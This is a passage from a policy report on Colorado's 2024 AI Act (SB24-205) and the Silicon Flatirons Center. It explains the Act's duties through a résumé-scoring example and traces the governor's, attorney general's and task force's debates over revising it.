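# The Silicon Flatirons Center and the Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act (SB24-205)

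## The Center and what the 2024 law required

The Silicon Flatirons Center for Law, Technology, and Entrepreneurship (the Center) is a technology law and policy center at the University of Colorado Law School in Boulder. Phil Weiser, now Colorado's attorney general, founded it in 1999. According to its own history, the Center started with a conference series on technology policy, and academics, officials and industry leaders met at the first conference to discuss policy responses to the internet. The series became an annual broadband conference where, according to the Center, the legal scholar Tim Wu coined the term "network neutrality". Since 2017 the annual conference has covered technology law more broadly.

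In May 2024 Colorado enacted Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 Act), one of the first comprehensive state AI laws in the United States. It targeted discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. The Act never took effect in practice. Lawmakers moved the start of its duties from February 1 to June 30, 2026, then replaced the Act before the second date, according to *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, a summary by the law firm Constangy. Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce it in the meantime, according to *Colorado's AI Landscape*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The old provisions stay in the statutes until January 1, 2027, the start date in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

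### The Center's events and people

Harry Surden, a law professor, directs the Center's Artificial Intelligence Initiative. Opening a conference in March 2025, Surden said that the Center exists to "initiate, sustain, and elevate public conversations" about technology, law, policy and entrepreneurship, and to prepare students for work in those fields (transcript, Silicon Flatirons, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomous Systems, and Law Conference*, 2025). Surden added that academic events are typically professors talking to other professors. The Center also wants officials, companies and nonprofits to attend.

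That account comes from an insider and describes an aim, but the guest lists support it reasonably well. Between July 2023 and June 2024, the year in which Colorado passed the Act, the Center held 19 conferences and events with 157 guest speakers and more than 3,000 attendees, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Impact Report 2023–2024*. The speakers included a US senator, two federal communications commissioners, staff from Google and Comcast, and the head of the advocacy group Public Knowledge. Some of the events came close to the Act's subject. In February 2024 graduate students competed to advise an imaginary company on using AI to manage its employees' performance, and in April a session dealt with bias in generative AI. The competition took place two months before the bill was introduced, and the April session concerned lawyers and courts, so neither counts as work on the Act.

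Companies help pay for the Center's work. Supporters that year included AT&T, Comcast, Verizon, Charter and many law firms. The Center's board had members from Google and from ADP, a payroll and human-resources company. Some of these firms had an obvious interest in how a state regulates AI, but a donor list is not evidence of what anyone said at an event.

Five people recur in this report. Weiser held two roles at once: Silicon Flatirons listed him as founder and "Distinguished Advisor" while he was attorney general. He speaks about the Act as a public official, not for the Center. Brad Bernthal, a law professor who specializes in entrepreneurial law and early-stage finance, became executive director on June 1, 2023, according to BizWest's *Bernthal named executive director of Silicon Flatirons* (2023). He was running the Center when the Act passed. Matt Schmit took over on November 1, 2025.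 He is a former Minnesota state senator who later launched the Illinois Office of Broadband, according to the University of Colorado Law School's *Matt Schmit Joins Silicon Flatirons as New Executive Director* (2025). Surden, who runs the AI initiative, was interim director before Bernthal. Margot Kaminski, also a law professor, directs the Privacy Initiative. She spent the spring of 2024, when the bill went through the legislature, in Europe on a fellowship to study comparative AI law.

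### Four weeks in the legislature

The bill went through the legislature in four weeks. Its sponsors introduced it in the Senate on April 10, 2024, and the Senate passed it on May 3 by 23 votes to 11. The House received it that day and passed an amended version on May 8 by 41 to 22. Within hours, the Senate accepted the changes and passed the bill again, 28 to 7. *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Colorado General Assembly's official bill page, lists these dates and votes. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations on May 17, as the employment-law blog Workforce Bulletin reported. The Act became law that day, but its duties for companies were not due to apply until February 1, 2026, more than 20 months later. This section uses the Act's original dates.

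### Which software and which decisions

Suppose a vendor licenses software that reads résumés and gives each applicant a score out of 100. A Colorado company with 200 employees uses it and interviews only people who score 70 or more. The company rejects an applicant from Denver who scores 58. Hiring is a good example because employers "will almost certainly be deployers", according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*.

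Nearly every duty in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), as enacted, depends on whether an AI system is high-risk. A system is high-risk if it makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a consumer gets something, or on its cost or terms, in one of eight areas: education, employment (including hiring), lending and finance, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

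Companies would probably have fought over the meaning of "substantial factor." The factor must come from an AI system, assist in making the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. The résumé score clearly qualifies, since 12 more points would have meant an interview. Having a recruiter sign off on each rejection would not have helped the employer, because the definition includes any AI prediction or recommendation about a person that serves as a basis for the decision. The harder case is a recruiter who reads every résumé before glancing at the score. The test is still whether the score could change the result, and showing that it rarely did would not settle the matter.

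Lawmakers excluded systems intended for "a narrow procedural task", a phrase they did not define. A program that converts résumés into a standard format would probably qualify, but a vendor would have a hard time arguing that a program that ranks people does. Lawmakers also excluded a list of everyday tools, including calculators, spreadsheets, spam filters and some chatbots. A listed tool loses its exclusion once it becomes a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

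The Act addressed algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people on a protected ground such as race, age, sex, disability or limited English proficiency. Software that marks down graduates of women's colleges would be an example of differential treatment, and a neutral-looking rule that falls harder on one group, such as a penalty for gaps in employment, would be an example of differential impact. Because the treatment or impact had to be unlawful, a difference in pass rates was not enough by itself. The definition also excluded a company's testing of its own system for bias and the use of AI solely to widen an applicant pool for diversity.

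The vendor in the example is a developer and the employer is a deployer. The employer could also become a developer by deliberately changing the software in a way that creates a new foreseeable risk of discrimination, for instance by retraining it on data about the employer's past hires. The applicant is a consumer, which the Act defines as a Colorado resident. A Wyoming resident who applied for the same job and got the same score would have had none of the rights described below.

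### Reasonable care, and how a company could show it

Both companies had to take reasonable care that their software did not expose consumers to algorithmic discrimination, as far as they knew of the risk or could reasonably have foreseen it. The vendor's duty covered only the intended and contracted uses of its product, while the employer's duty had no such limit. If the employer had violated the license by using the résumé tool to choose whom to lay off, only the vendor would have had a good defense.

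Reasonable care is a vague standard, and the Colorado General Assembly tied it to a checklist through a rebuttable presumption. If the attorney general sued, a company could show that it had met all the specific requirements for its role, plus any the attorney general had added by rule. The court would then presume that the company had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise, perhaps with internal emails showing that managers ignored engineers' warnings that older applicants scored too low. A company that skipped a requirement on the checklist violated the Act even if no applicant had suffered any discrimination.

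### What the vendor owed

Most of the vendor's checklist ran to the employer. From February 1, 2026, the vendor had to supply a statement of the software's foreseeable uses and its known harmful or inappropriate ones, together with documentation of:

- the kinds of data it had used for training, and how it had checked those sources for bias and suitability;
- the software's purpose, intended outputs and known limitations, including foreseeable risks of discrimination;
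- how it had tested the software before offering it, and what it had done to reduce the risks;
- how a person should use and monitor the software, and how not to use it.

For the résumé tool, such a file might include a warning that the training data came mostly from office jobs and that scores for warehouse applicants are unreliable. As far as feasible, the vendor also had to pass on the information the employer needed for its own impact assessment.

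The vendor had to disclose less to the public. It had to post a statement, on its website or in a public inventory, describing the types of high-risk systems it offered and how it managed the risks of discrimination. It had to update the statement within 90 days of any substantial modification to those systems.

The vendor could withhold trade secrets, legally protected information and information whose disclosure would create a security risk. This looks like a weakness in the law, because the employer's impact assessment had to cover only what the employer reasonably knew or could obtain. A vendor that defined its trade secrets broadly would have left the employer with an assessment that had little detail but might still have complied.

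### What the employer owed before the decision

The employer needed a risk management program with written principles, processes and named responsibilities for finding and reducing discrimination risks. It had to update the program regularly for as long as it used the software. Whether the program was adequate depended on the employer's size, the system's uses, the sensitivity of the data and recognized guidance, such as the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

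The employer also had to complete an impact assessment, or have a contractor complete one, when it deployed the software, at least once a year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification becoming available. The assessment had to explain why and how the employer used the software, whether it posed foreseeable risks of discrimination and what the employer had done about them, what data the software used and what outputs it produced, how the employer measured its performance, and how the employer monitored it. The employer had to keep these records for at least three years after it last used the software. Separately, it had to check every year that the software was not causing discrimination.

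Applicants would not normally have seen any of this. The attorney general could require an employer to hand over the assessment within 90 days, but the Colorado General Assembly exempted it from the state's open records law. Employers had to tell the public, in a website statement, what types of high-risk systems they used, how they managed the systems' risks, and what information they collected.

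The employer had to notify the applicant beforehand that a high-risk system would make the decision or be a substantial factor in it. The notice also had to give the system's purpose, a plain-language description of the system, the nature of the decision and the employer's contact details. If the state's privacy law gave the applicant a right to opt out of profiling, the notice had to mention that too. A sensible employer would have put all of this on the application page. A separate rule covered any AI system meant to interact with consumers, such as a chatbot on that page, whether or not it was high-risk. People had to be told that they were dealing with AI, unless it was obvious.

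### What the rejected applicant could get

The rejection triggered further duties. The employer had to give the applicant the principal reasons for the decision, including how and to what extent the software had contributed, what type of data it had processed and where the data came from. In the example, the employer might write that it interviews only people who score at least 70, that this application scored 58, and that the score was based on the résumé and an online questionnaire.

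The applicant could then correct wrong personal data. If the software had misread a date and counted two years of experience where there were twelve, this would have been the remedy. The applicant could also appeal, with review by a human being if that was technically feasible. (The employer could refuse an appeal that was not in the applicant's own interest, as when delay might endanger someone's life, but that exception has little to do with hiring.)

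It is unclear how much the appeal would have helped applicants. The text sets no deadline for the explanation or the appeal, and no standard for the reviewer, who could in principle have looked at the same score for a minute and confirmed it. The attorney general had the power to write rules on the contents of notices, which might have addressed some of these omissions. Still, an applicant who learned about a misread date after the company had filled the job would have gained very little.

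### When the software turns out to discriminate

Discrimination shows up across many applicants, so one rejection is almost no evidence of it. The employer's annual review might show that applicants over 50 reach the 70-point mark half as often as younger applicants with similar experience. If the employer concludes that the software has caused algorithmic discrimination, it must notify the attorney general within 90 days of the discovery.

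The vendor had a separate 90-day deadline, which ran from when its own testing showed that the deployed software had caused discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so, or from when an employer sent it a credible report. The vendor then had to disclose the known or foreseeable risks to the attorney general and to every known customer and other developer of the system. The employer's threshold for reporting was higher, because it had to report only discrimination that the system "has caused". Since the definition covered only unlawful effects, the employer would in practice have been reporting a legal conclusion against itself, which gave it some reason not to reach that conclusion. The employer's report went to the attorney general, and no provision required the employer to warn the vendor or the applicants whom the software had already screened out.

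### Exemptions and enforcement

The law required less of small employers. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessment, the annual review and the website statement if it did not train the system on its own data, used it only as the vendor intended, and passed on to consumers any suitable impact assessment from the vendor. Because of that last condition, an applicant to a 30-person firm might have been able to read an impact assessment that an applicant to a large company could not. The small deployer still had to use reasonable care, and its applicants kept their rights to notice, explanation, correction and appeal.

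The Act also treated insurers as compliant if they were subject to Colorado's rules on insurance algorithms, and banks if their regulators examined them under equivalent AI standards. It exempted systems approved by a federal agency such as the Food and Drug Administration. It also exempted some work under federal contracts, but not where the AI helped make decisions about employment or housing. Anyone relying on an exemption had to prove that it applied.

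Only the attorney general, who in 2024 was the Center's founder, could enforce the Act. Each violation was a deceptive trade practice under state consumer law, with a civil penalty of up to $20,000, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024). A company had a defense if it found and fixed the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. As written, this framework requirement was stricter than the one for the risk program, because a company that relied on the NIST framework also had to follow the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, unless it followed an equivalent framework or one that the attorney general had approved.

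The Colorado General Assembly barred private lawsuits under the Act but left existing rights alone, so the rejected applicant could complain to Weiser's office or sue under older discrimination law. In that lawsuit, the employer could not have used the Act's presumption of reasonable care.

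## The governor's reservations and the attorney general's 2024 speech at the Center

Governor Polis signed the 2024 Act but asked legislators in a letter to change it. Four weeks later Attorney General Weiser joined him in promising a revision, and in September Weiser explained his own doubts in a speech at the Center. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The Act required companies, in advance, to look for discrimination and tell people about their software, while its critics wanted the state to step in only after something had gone wrong.

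### Polis's signing letter

The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that people at the Capitol had speculated that Polis would veto the bill. His administration had already urged Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and the bill's main sponsor, to settle for a task force. Rodriguez had worked with a Connecticut senator, James Maroney, on identical bills that other states could copy. When Connecticut's governor threatened a veto there, Rodriguez chose to go ahead alone rather than drop his bill, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*.

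In the letter, Polis objected to the burden on companies. He wrote that the Act created a "complex compliance regime" for developers and deployers, with only narrow exceptions for small deployers, and he worried about its effect on an industry that was producing important advances. Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* quotes both passages.

In his most specific objection, Polis wrote that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent". Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024) reported that he encouraged legislators to reexamine that idea.

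This description of discrimination law is too narrow. Most federal discrimination laws recognize both intentional disparate treatment and disparate impact, which need not be intentional, according to *Federal and State Anti-Discrimination Laws*, a chapter in a legal reference work. The Colorado General Assembly had also limited the Act to "unlawful" treatment or impact. Reason Foundation's *Colorado's attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won't protect consumers* backed Polis by arguing that statistical patterns alone would now count as discrimination, but the word "unlawful" weakens that argument.

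Polis's objection was easier to defend if he meant that the Act punished carelessness. The employment lawyers Ray, Argento and colleagues read him that way in *Colorado's Landmark AI Legislation Would Create Significant Compliance Burden for Employers*. They described Colorado as the first state to impose a broad duty of reasonable care on companies that build or use AI for hiring and consumer services. A vendor could breach that duty through poor testing alone. But a law limited to intentional discrimination would have missed most of what worried the sponsors, since a résumé program can mark down older applicants without anyone wanting it to.

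Polis also wrote that a patchwork of state rules would hold back innovation and competition, and that he preferred a federal law that would preempt them, according to Denver7's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs AI bill, several others into law*. He questioned the effect of a separate discrimination framework for AI alone.

The governor asked legislators to "significantly improve" the Act before 2026, and he wanted industry and other interested groups to help fine-tune it until then. If Congress did not step in, he wanted the legislature to pass another bill to align the Act with evidence-based findings about the industry. He signed anyway because he considered the guardrails, the long timeline and the limits in the final version adequate, and because he hoped to advance a national conversation. The timeline probably mattered most. Earlier in May he had told reporters that the 2026 start left ample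 time for improvements.

### The five areas in the June letter

Business leaders did not wait for the next session. Some 200 of them wrote to the governor about the new law, Colorado Politics (2024) reported. On June 13, 2024, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) published a joint letter promising "a process to revise the new law". They relayed a fear among Colorado companies that a broad definition of AI, combined with proactive disclosure, would raise costs, cost jobs and make it harder to attract capital. They named five areas for work:

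- narrowing the definition of AI systems to the most high-risk ones, in line with federal measures and with other states that have large technology sectors;
- regulating the developers of those systems rather than smaller companies that use AI inside other firms' software;
- replacing proactive disclosure with traditional enforcement, in which the attorney general investigates after the fact;
- "making clear" that a consumer's right of appeal means an appeal to the attorney general, with the Colorado Civil Rights Commission also available for complaints of discrimination;
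- considering other ways to welcome innovation while preventing discrimination, especially for early-stage companies.

The three officials presented the fourth change as a clarification, but it would have replaced the appeal to the employer, which applicants could make without alleging discrimination. Under the June proposal, applicants would have had to suspect discrimination and persuade a state office to investigate.

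The second change had its own problem, because small companies also build AI. Logan Cerkovnik, who ran the Denver startup Thumper.ai, told Colorado Newsline that he feared liability if a bank or an employer misused his general-purpose tool on loan applications or résumés. The limits on a developer's duty of care should have eased that fear, but shifting more of the law's burden to developers would not have helped companies like his.

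The signers also said they were open to delaying the Act to match other states' rules. The Colorado Sun (2024) noted after the letter came out that legislators could not change the law before January 2025 without a special session. Rodriguez was still defending the law at a conference of state legislators in August, though he had agreed to explore changes, according to Axios' *Colorado's AI bill in national spotlight* (2024).

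Weiser's signature is harder to explain. The Sum & Substance reported that his office had testified in the spring that the bill had too few guardrails. By June, the office had committed to removing some. The official record of one House hearing, the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024), lists the office's witness as neutral, which is compatible with the reported testimony because a neutral witness can raise concerns.

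### The event of September 17, 2024

The Center held "Privacy at the State Level: An Attorney General's Perspective" over lunch at the law school. It partnered on the event with the State Center, which offers training and resources to government lawyers, and Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. Silicon Flatirons' *Privacy at the State Level* (2024) sets out the program. The organizers asked what regulators had learned from enforcing privacy law, how states should coordinate with each other and federal regulators, how to balance consumer protection against innovation, and how to involve the public in technology policy. They also asked which lessons from privacy carry over to AI, but none of the published questions mentioned the 2024 Act.

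Weiser gave the keynote, and Mihir Kshirsagar of the Princeton center then moderated an hour-long panel. Stevie DeGroff worked in Weiser's office, and Chandler Crenshaw worked for Virginia's attorney general. Katie Cramer of Perkins Coie and Andrea Maciejewski of Greenberg Traurig came from private law firms, and Margot Kaminski came from the Colorado law faculty. Nobody on the panel represented a consumer group or an AI company.

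Weiser spoke as attorney general, and his office published the text. He devoted most of it to AI, and he was considerably more doubtful about the Act than the event's title would suggest. (His criticism became sharper in 2025.)

### Harm, precaution and four questions

*Developing a True North for Regulating AI* (Weiser, 2024) began with two approaches to new technology. Under the precautionary principle, which Weiser associated with the European Union, uncertainty about a technology's effects can justify severely limiting it or even refusing to allow tests. Under the harm principle, regulators ask whether the harm exceeds the benefits. Weiser favored the harm principle, and his model was the Obama administration's 2011 guidance on nanotechnology, which called for using the best scientific evidence to weigh harms against benefits and for rules flexible enough to change with new evidence.

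It is unclear how much this counts against the Act, which banned no system. Risk regulation typically assumes that people will adopt a technology despite its harms, as Kaminski argued in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), and the Act fits that description. An employer could keep using the résumé software if it assessed and managed the risks. According to Weiser himself, the nanotechnology guidance also emphasized risk assessment and management.

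Weiser then raised four questions about any AI law. How does it define AI, since a careless definition could cover most software? Is an AI-specific law needed, or would general laws be enough? Have established companies pushed for rules that they can handle but newcomers cannot? Would one state's rules drive the technology elsewhere or make it more expensive to use?

Critics such as the Colorado Technology Association complained that the Act's definition could describe all software, but they overlooked how few duties applied to systems that were not high-risk.

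The third question had some basis in the bill's history. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told The Colorado Sun that the bill basically originated in model legislation written by a human-resources technology company. Workday, which sells human-resources software, said it had worked with legislators in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. It also congratulated Polis on the Act. This history is suggestive, but a large vendor's approval does not establish that the rules would have kept smaller vendors out.

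### Disclosure first or review afterwards

The second question was whether AI needs its own law. Weiser said that guarding against discrimination was important, but that it remained open whether to do so through advance measures, such as disclosure, or through later review, which he noted is more common in discrimination law. He said the state should not add requirements if current safeguards were sufficient.

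Weiser oddly defined "sufficient" to mean that disclosure requirements would cost consumers more than they gained. Whether existing law is sufficient is a separate question from whether disclosure is worth its cost. Existing law could leave many victims without help even if a particular disclosure rule were too expensive, and a cheap notice might be worth having even if existing law worked fairly well. He also described a question as open when the June letter had already taken a side on it.

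Several of Weiser's examples favored imposing duties before harm occurs. Dutch tax authorities had used a self-learning model to look for childcare benefit fraud, without human oversight or a risk assessment. They wrongly accused as many as 26,000 parents, and more than a thousand children ended up in foster care, harm that a later review could not undo. Weiser also described how Robert Pitofsky, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission in the 1990s, at first wanted internet companies to publish privacy policies and face action if they broke them, but after several years concluded that privacy needed a more comprehensive regime. And in 2023 Colorado had led 23 states in advising the US Commerce Department to combine transparency, testing and assessment with later enforcement. The states saw potential benefits in impact assessments for high-risk AI, which is close to what the Act required.

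Weiser wanted to reserve advance obligations for uses with material risks, and suggested that human involvement might be a sufficient guardrail in some of them, as when software recommends a diagnosis and a doctor decides. Kaminski gives an example that casts some doubt on this. NarxCare software flags patients at risk of abusing opioids, and its maker maintains that doctors and pharmacists have the final say. But most states require them to consult such databases and screening tools or risk losing their licenses, and police use the databases to identify doctors who prescribe too much. A doctor therefore has strong reasons to refuse a patient the software flags.

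### Developers, privacy law and the risk of acting alone

Weiser argued that broad duties on deployers could reach almost every public and private body, because AI was becoming part of ordinary software. He thought it more appropriate to require a reasonable level of risk assessment from developers. This is a good argument against regulating every deployer, but the Act's main deployer duties were limited to high-risk systems. Employers also control things that vendors do not. In the résumé example, the employer chose 70 as the cut-off and knew whom it had turned away. A vendor could test its scores thoroughly without knowing how a particular employer used them.

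Weiser contrasted the Act with the Colorado Privacy Act of 2021. He said lawmakers and his office had consulted widely on the privacy law and its rules, relied on principles rather than detailed prescriptions tied to current technology, and given companies a chance to fix problems before facing penalties. The AI law, he said, came late in the session, with much less back-and-forth. His criticism of the process is fair for Colorado, although Rodriguez had borrowed heavily from a Connecticut bill on which Maroney had gathered comments for months, according to Pluribus News.

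The privacy law that Weiser held up as a model is a weaker precedent on timing, because it also imposes duties before any harm occurs. For example, a company needs a person's consent before it uses sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

Weiser ended with the danger of Colorado acting alone. At worst, he said, the Act would be out of step with other states and would discourage entrepreneurs. The best outcome would be for Congress to legislate or for states to coordinate their laws, as they had on privacy. He didn't estimate the compliance costs or how many companies might leave. As Ray and colleagues pointed out, the Act limited some duplication by letting an employer reuse an impact assessment prepared under another law if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect. Still, Weiser's worry was reasonable in September 2024, because Connecticut's bill had died and no federal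 law seemed likely soon.

### Is enforcement after the fact enough?

Existing law applies to discrimination by software. Weiser cited a federal action against Citigroup, which had used software to deny credit to Armenian Americans. The regulator relied on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and didn't need an AI statute. In asking Polis for a veto, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that nobody had analyzed the gaps in existing law before introducing the bill. That complaint is reasonable, though the gaps may still be large.

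Advance duties also have drawbacks. Ray and colleagues warned that when software screens thousands of applicants for one opening, every rejected applicant could ask for human review, and the appeals could overwhelm the hiring process.

But the regulator had called Citigroup's discrimination intentional, and existing law is best suited to intentional cases. Kaminski describes a harder case, in which health systems and insurers used an algorithm to pick out high-risk patients for extra care, with past health costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because of unequal health care and other social factors, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. This cut the number of Black patients it identified for the program by more than half. Researchers uncovered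 the problem in 2019. A patient the software passed over would probably never have known there was anything to complain about.

The main difficulty with waiting for complaints is that people may not know they have anything to complain about. Suppose the résumé software scores older applicants too low and the applicant from Denver is 55. Without a duty of notice, the applicant sees an ordinary rejection and does not know that software produced a score, let alone that it treats older people differently. The evidence is in the employer's and the vendor's records.

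Consumer advocates made versions of this argument. After lawmakers delayed the Act in 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote that impact assessments give companies a duty to find problems, instead of "doing nothing until an individual subjected to a high-risk system comes forward". It added that transparency makes other protections easier to enforce. *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)*, the Public Interest Coalition's slides for legislators, lists direct, proactive notice among the provisions the groups liked. The coalition included the Colorado AFL-CIO, which had testified against the bill in May 2024. In December 2024, 13 labor, consumer and civil rights groups urged legislators to keep the Act's key protections, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Coalition of Advocates Calling for Pro-Consumer Updates* (2024).

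The Colorado Technology Association, which opposed the Act, objected that consumers would not know whether discrimination had caused a decision and so could appeal any decision they disliked, The Colorado Sun reported. That may be a good argument against a broad right of appeal, but if consumers cannot recognize discrimination, an enforcement system that depends on their complaints will also miss a lot of it.

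The attorney general could investigate without a complaint, but would first have to know which companies to investigate. EFF doubted that any agency would have the resources to investigate every violation, which was already a problem under the Act and would be worse if companies disclosed less. After-the-fact liability can also discourage companies from testing. In an article on tort law and the most advanced AI models, Ramakrishnan argued that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks. Though hiring software is a different setting, the incentive looks similar, and the Act countered it by requiring an annual review for most employers.

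Kaminski had published a more general argument for advance regulation before Colorado had a bill. AI systems are opaque, so an injured person may struggle to show what caused the harm. Programmers often cannot foresee the harm, which makes lawsuits a weaker deterrent, and the need for technical experts makes litigation expensive. Advance rules avoid some of these problems. They can change a system's design before it hurts anyone, and they do not depend on individuals to assert their rights. Kaminski counted herself among the scholars who had made this argument, and thought there were good reasons for at least some such regulation.

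Kaminski did not think risk regulation was enough, however. It tends to assume that companies should use the technology once they have fixed it, even where it might be better not to use it at all. It handles hard-to-measure harms poorly, and it can make policy choices look like technical ones. It also typically does not compensate the people it fails to protect. The 2024 Act had this last weakness because it barred private lawsuits. On her account, Weiser's choice between advance duties and later enforcement frames the problem poorly, because each can do things the other cannot.

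The argument about what applicants can know supports some of the Act's duties better than others. The case for notice is strong, because later enforcement depends on a victim or an official being able to learn that a system was involved. But notice would not have told the applicant from Denver that the software was biased, which only testing across many applicants could show. It is less clear whether the state needed annual assessments, a formal risk program and reports to the attorney general to get that testing done, and neither Weiser nor the advocates offered much evidence on it. The 2026 Act requires transparency and gives consumers certain rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), but drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the reports of discrimination to the attorney general, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*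 (2026) explains.

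## The state task force and the Center's panels in early 2025

After the June 2024 letter, the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force (the Task Force) took up the work of revising the 2024 Act. The Act's main sponsor chaired it, and its members included prominent critics and defenders of the law. They met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. Their report described the extent of their disagreement and proposed no new wording for the Act. Two days after the last meeting, the Task Force's vice chair spoke about state AI law at the Center's annual Flagship Conference.

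### Who sat on the Task Force

The Task Force replaced an earlier one on facial recognition. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1468* (2024) gave it 26 seats, most of them reserved for particular interests, such as labor, disability, schools, law enforcement, small business and finance. The governor and legislative leaders from both parties filled 24 seats. The other two went to the attorney general and the state's chief information officer, or to people they designated.

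In the bill, lawmakers asked for recommendations on ten issues, including the definition of AI, notices to consumers, biometric technology and "clear quantitative benchmarks" for measuring algorithmic discrimination. The bill does not mention the 2024 Act, but the members concentrated on it because Polis was relying on them to work out the revision he had promised. They never proposed a benchmark, although one would help employers judge, for example, how large a difference should worry them if their software advances older applicants less often than younger ones.

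Rodriguez chaired the Task Force, and Representative Brianna Titone, another sponsor of the Act, was vice chair. Polis appointed Loren Furman, president of the state's chamber of commerce (Colorado Chamber, 2024). House Speaker McCluskie appointed Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports and Jon Nordmark, whose company Iterate.ai sells technology for building AI systems (McCluskie, 2024). Many members also testified, and six of the 14 speakers on the October 21 agenda were members (Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, 2024).

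Margot Kaminski was the only one of the Center's faculty directors on the Task Force. She had run the Privacy Initiative since 2017 and had served on the facial recognition task force, according to Colorado Law's *Professor Margot Kaminski Named Moses Lasky Professor of Law* (2025). McCluskie gave her a seat for someone from academia or a national nonprofit, so she did not represent the Center. She gave the Task Force a presentation on legal and technical definitions of AI on September 16, 2024, the day before she joined the Center's panel after Weiser's keynote. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) lists her under her university and includes no presentation by the Center.

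Another member, Vivek Krishnamurthy, is presumably the Colorado law professor of that name. He moderated a panel for the Center in April 2025, but Silicon Flatirons' *Our Team* does not list him. Weiser was not a member, so a designee presumably took the attorney general's seat. His office also gave a presentation in November.

### What companies and consumer groups wanted

Large technology companies objected less to the Act than small ones did. At the October meeting, Microsoft's Ryan Harkins said that its general approach was "not a bad place to start", and IBM's Ryan Hagemann thought the law was in fairly good shape, according to The Colorado Sun's *Task force talks revisions to Colorado's controversial artificial intelligence law* (2024). Both companies had supported the similar bill that failed in Connecticut. But Harkins objected to notifying the attorney general whenever a system was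 "reasonably likely" to discriminate, saying that unclear cases would flood the office with notices. Google's Alice Friend wanted different approaches for different industries.

Founders of smaller Colorado companies were alarmed, partly because they could not tell whether the Act covered them. Liz Giorgi runs Soona, which makes product images for online sellers and sometimes uses AI to enhance photographs of a health care device. She asked three attorneys whether this made Soona a provider of health care services and got three different answers. A Task Force member told her it did not, which is almost certainly right, since a photograph does not decide whether anyone gets care. Still, the uncertainty was a burden for a company of 110 people with no lawyer on staff. Luke Swanson, a Task Force member and the chief technology officer of the shopping app Ibotta, raised a harder question: whether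 offering shoppers a cash rebate was a financial service.

Nordmark said that Iterate.ai's customers used its technology to train their own systems, and that to comply, the company would have to know everything customers did with those systems. He overstated developers' duty of care, which covered only intended and contracted uses, but his worry had more basis for the documentation that developers had to give their customers.

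Seth Sternberg, a Task Force member who runs the home-care company Honor, thought the large companies could be relaxed because they had "1,000 compliance people". In September, Weiser had asked whether established companies were backing AI rules that newcomers could not handle. The October meeting gave that suspicion some support, and Hagemann conceded that small companies would need more resources to comply. But this is weak evidence that large companies backed rules as a strategy against smaller rivals. A company that already documents its systems may support a documentation rule because it considers the practice sensible, even though the rule would cost its smaller rivals more.

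Scherer was frustrated that the founders kept objecting to things the law did not require. He said that without disclosure, "you might as well not do regulation at all." This overstates the need for disclosure, as the federal action against Citigroup shows. Rodriguez warned the companies that he could probably get a much stronger policy through a ballot measure.

Business groups made their detailed requests on December 20. Champoux (2024), in *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*, spoke for the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber, and started from the June letter. The groups wanted:

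- narrower definitions, including those of algorithmic discrimination, high-risk systems and consequential decisions;
- no duty to report discrimination to the attorney general, who could demand documents only with reasonable cause to investigate a violation;
- a chance to fix violations before the state enforced the law;
- a channel for reporting concerns to the attorney general, in place of the consumer's right to appeal;
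- a start date in 2027.

The business groups' proposal went further than the June letter in limiting appeals. Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had at least described an appeal to the attorney general. Under the proposal, the rejected applicant from Denver could report a concern, which would help the attorney general decide what to investigate, but nobody would have to reconsider the rejection. The limit on demanding documents was also a problem because the attorney general would have needed reasonable cause to see an impact assessment, which might be the best evidence that a company had broken the law.

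Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, argued in its comments to the Task Force that lawmakers should have policed harm instead of regulating a technology. It also argued that the long list of exceptions to the definition of AI amounted to an admission that nobody could define it, but those exceptions actually applied to the category of high-risk systems.

Civil rights and consumer groups thought the Act was already too weak. They told the Task Force that the Act had so many loopholes that it might offer only minimal protection, according to The Sum & Substance's *Business leaders plead for changes in state’s new AI law*. The Task Force therefore faced two sides that wanted to amend the Act in opposite directions.

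### How the report sorted the disputes

The members held their last meeting on January 31, 2025, the day before their deadline. They had split into a public-interest camp and an industry camp, and they found little to agree on, according to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report*. In the report they sorted the proposed changes into four groups, by how close the parties were to agreement:

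- **Apparent agreement.** A "handful of relatively minor" changes, which the report does not identify.
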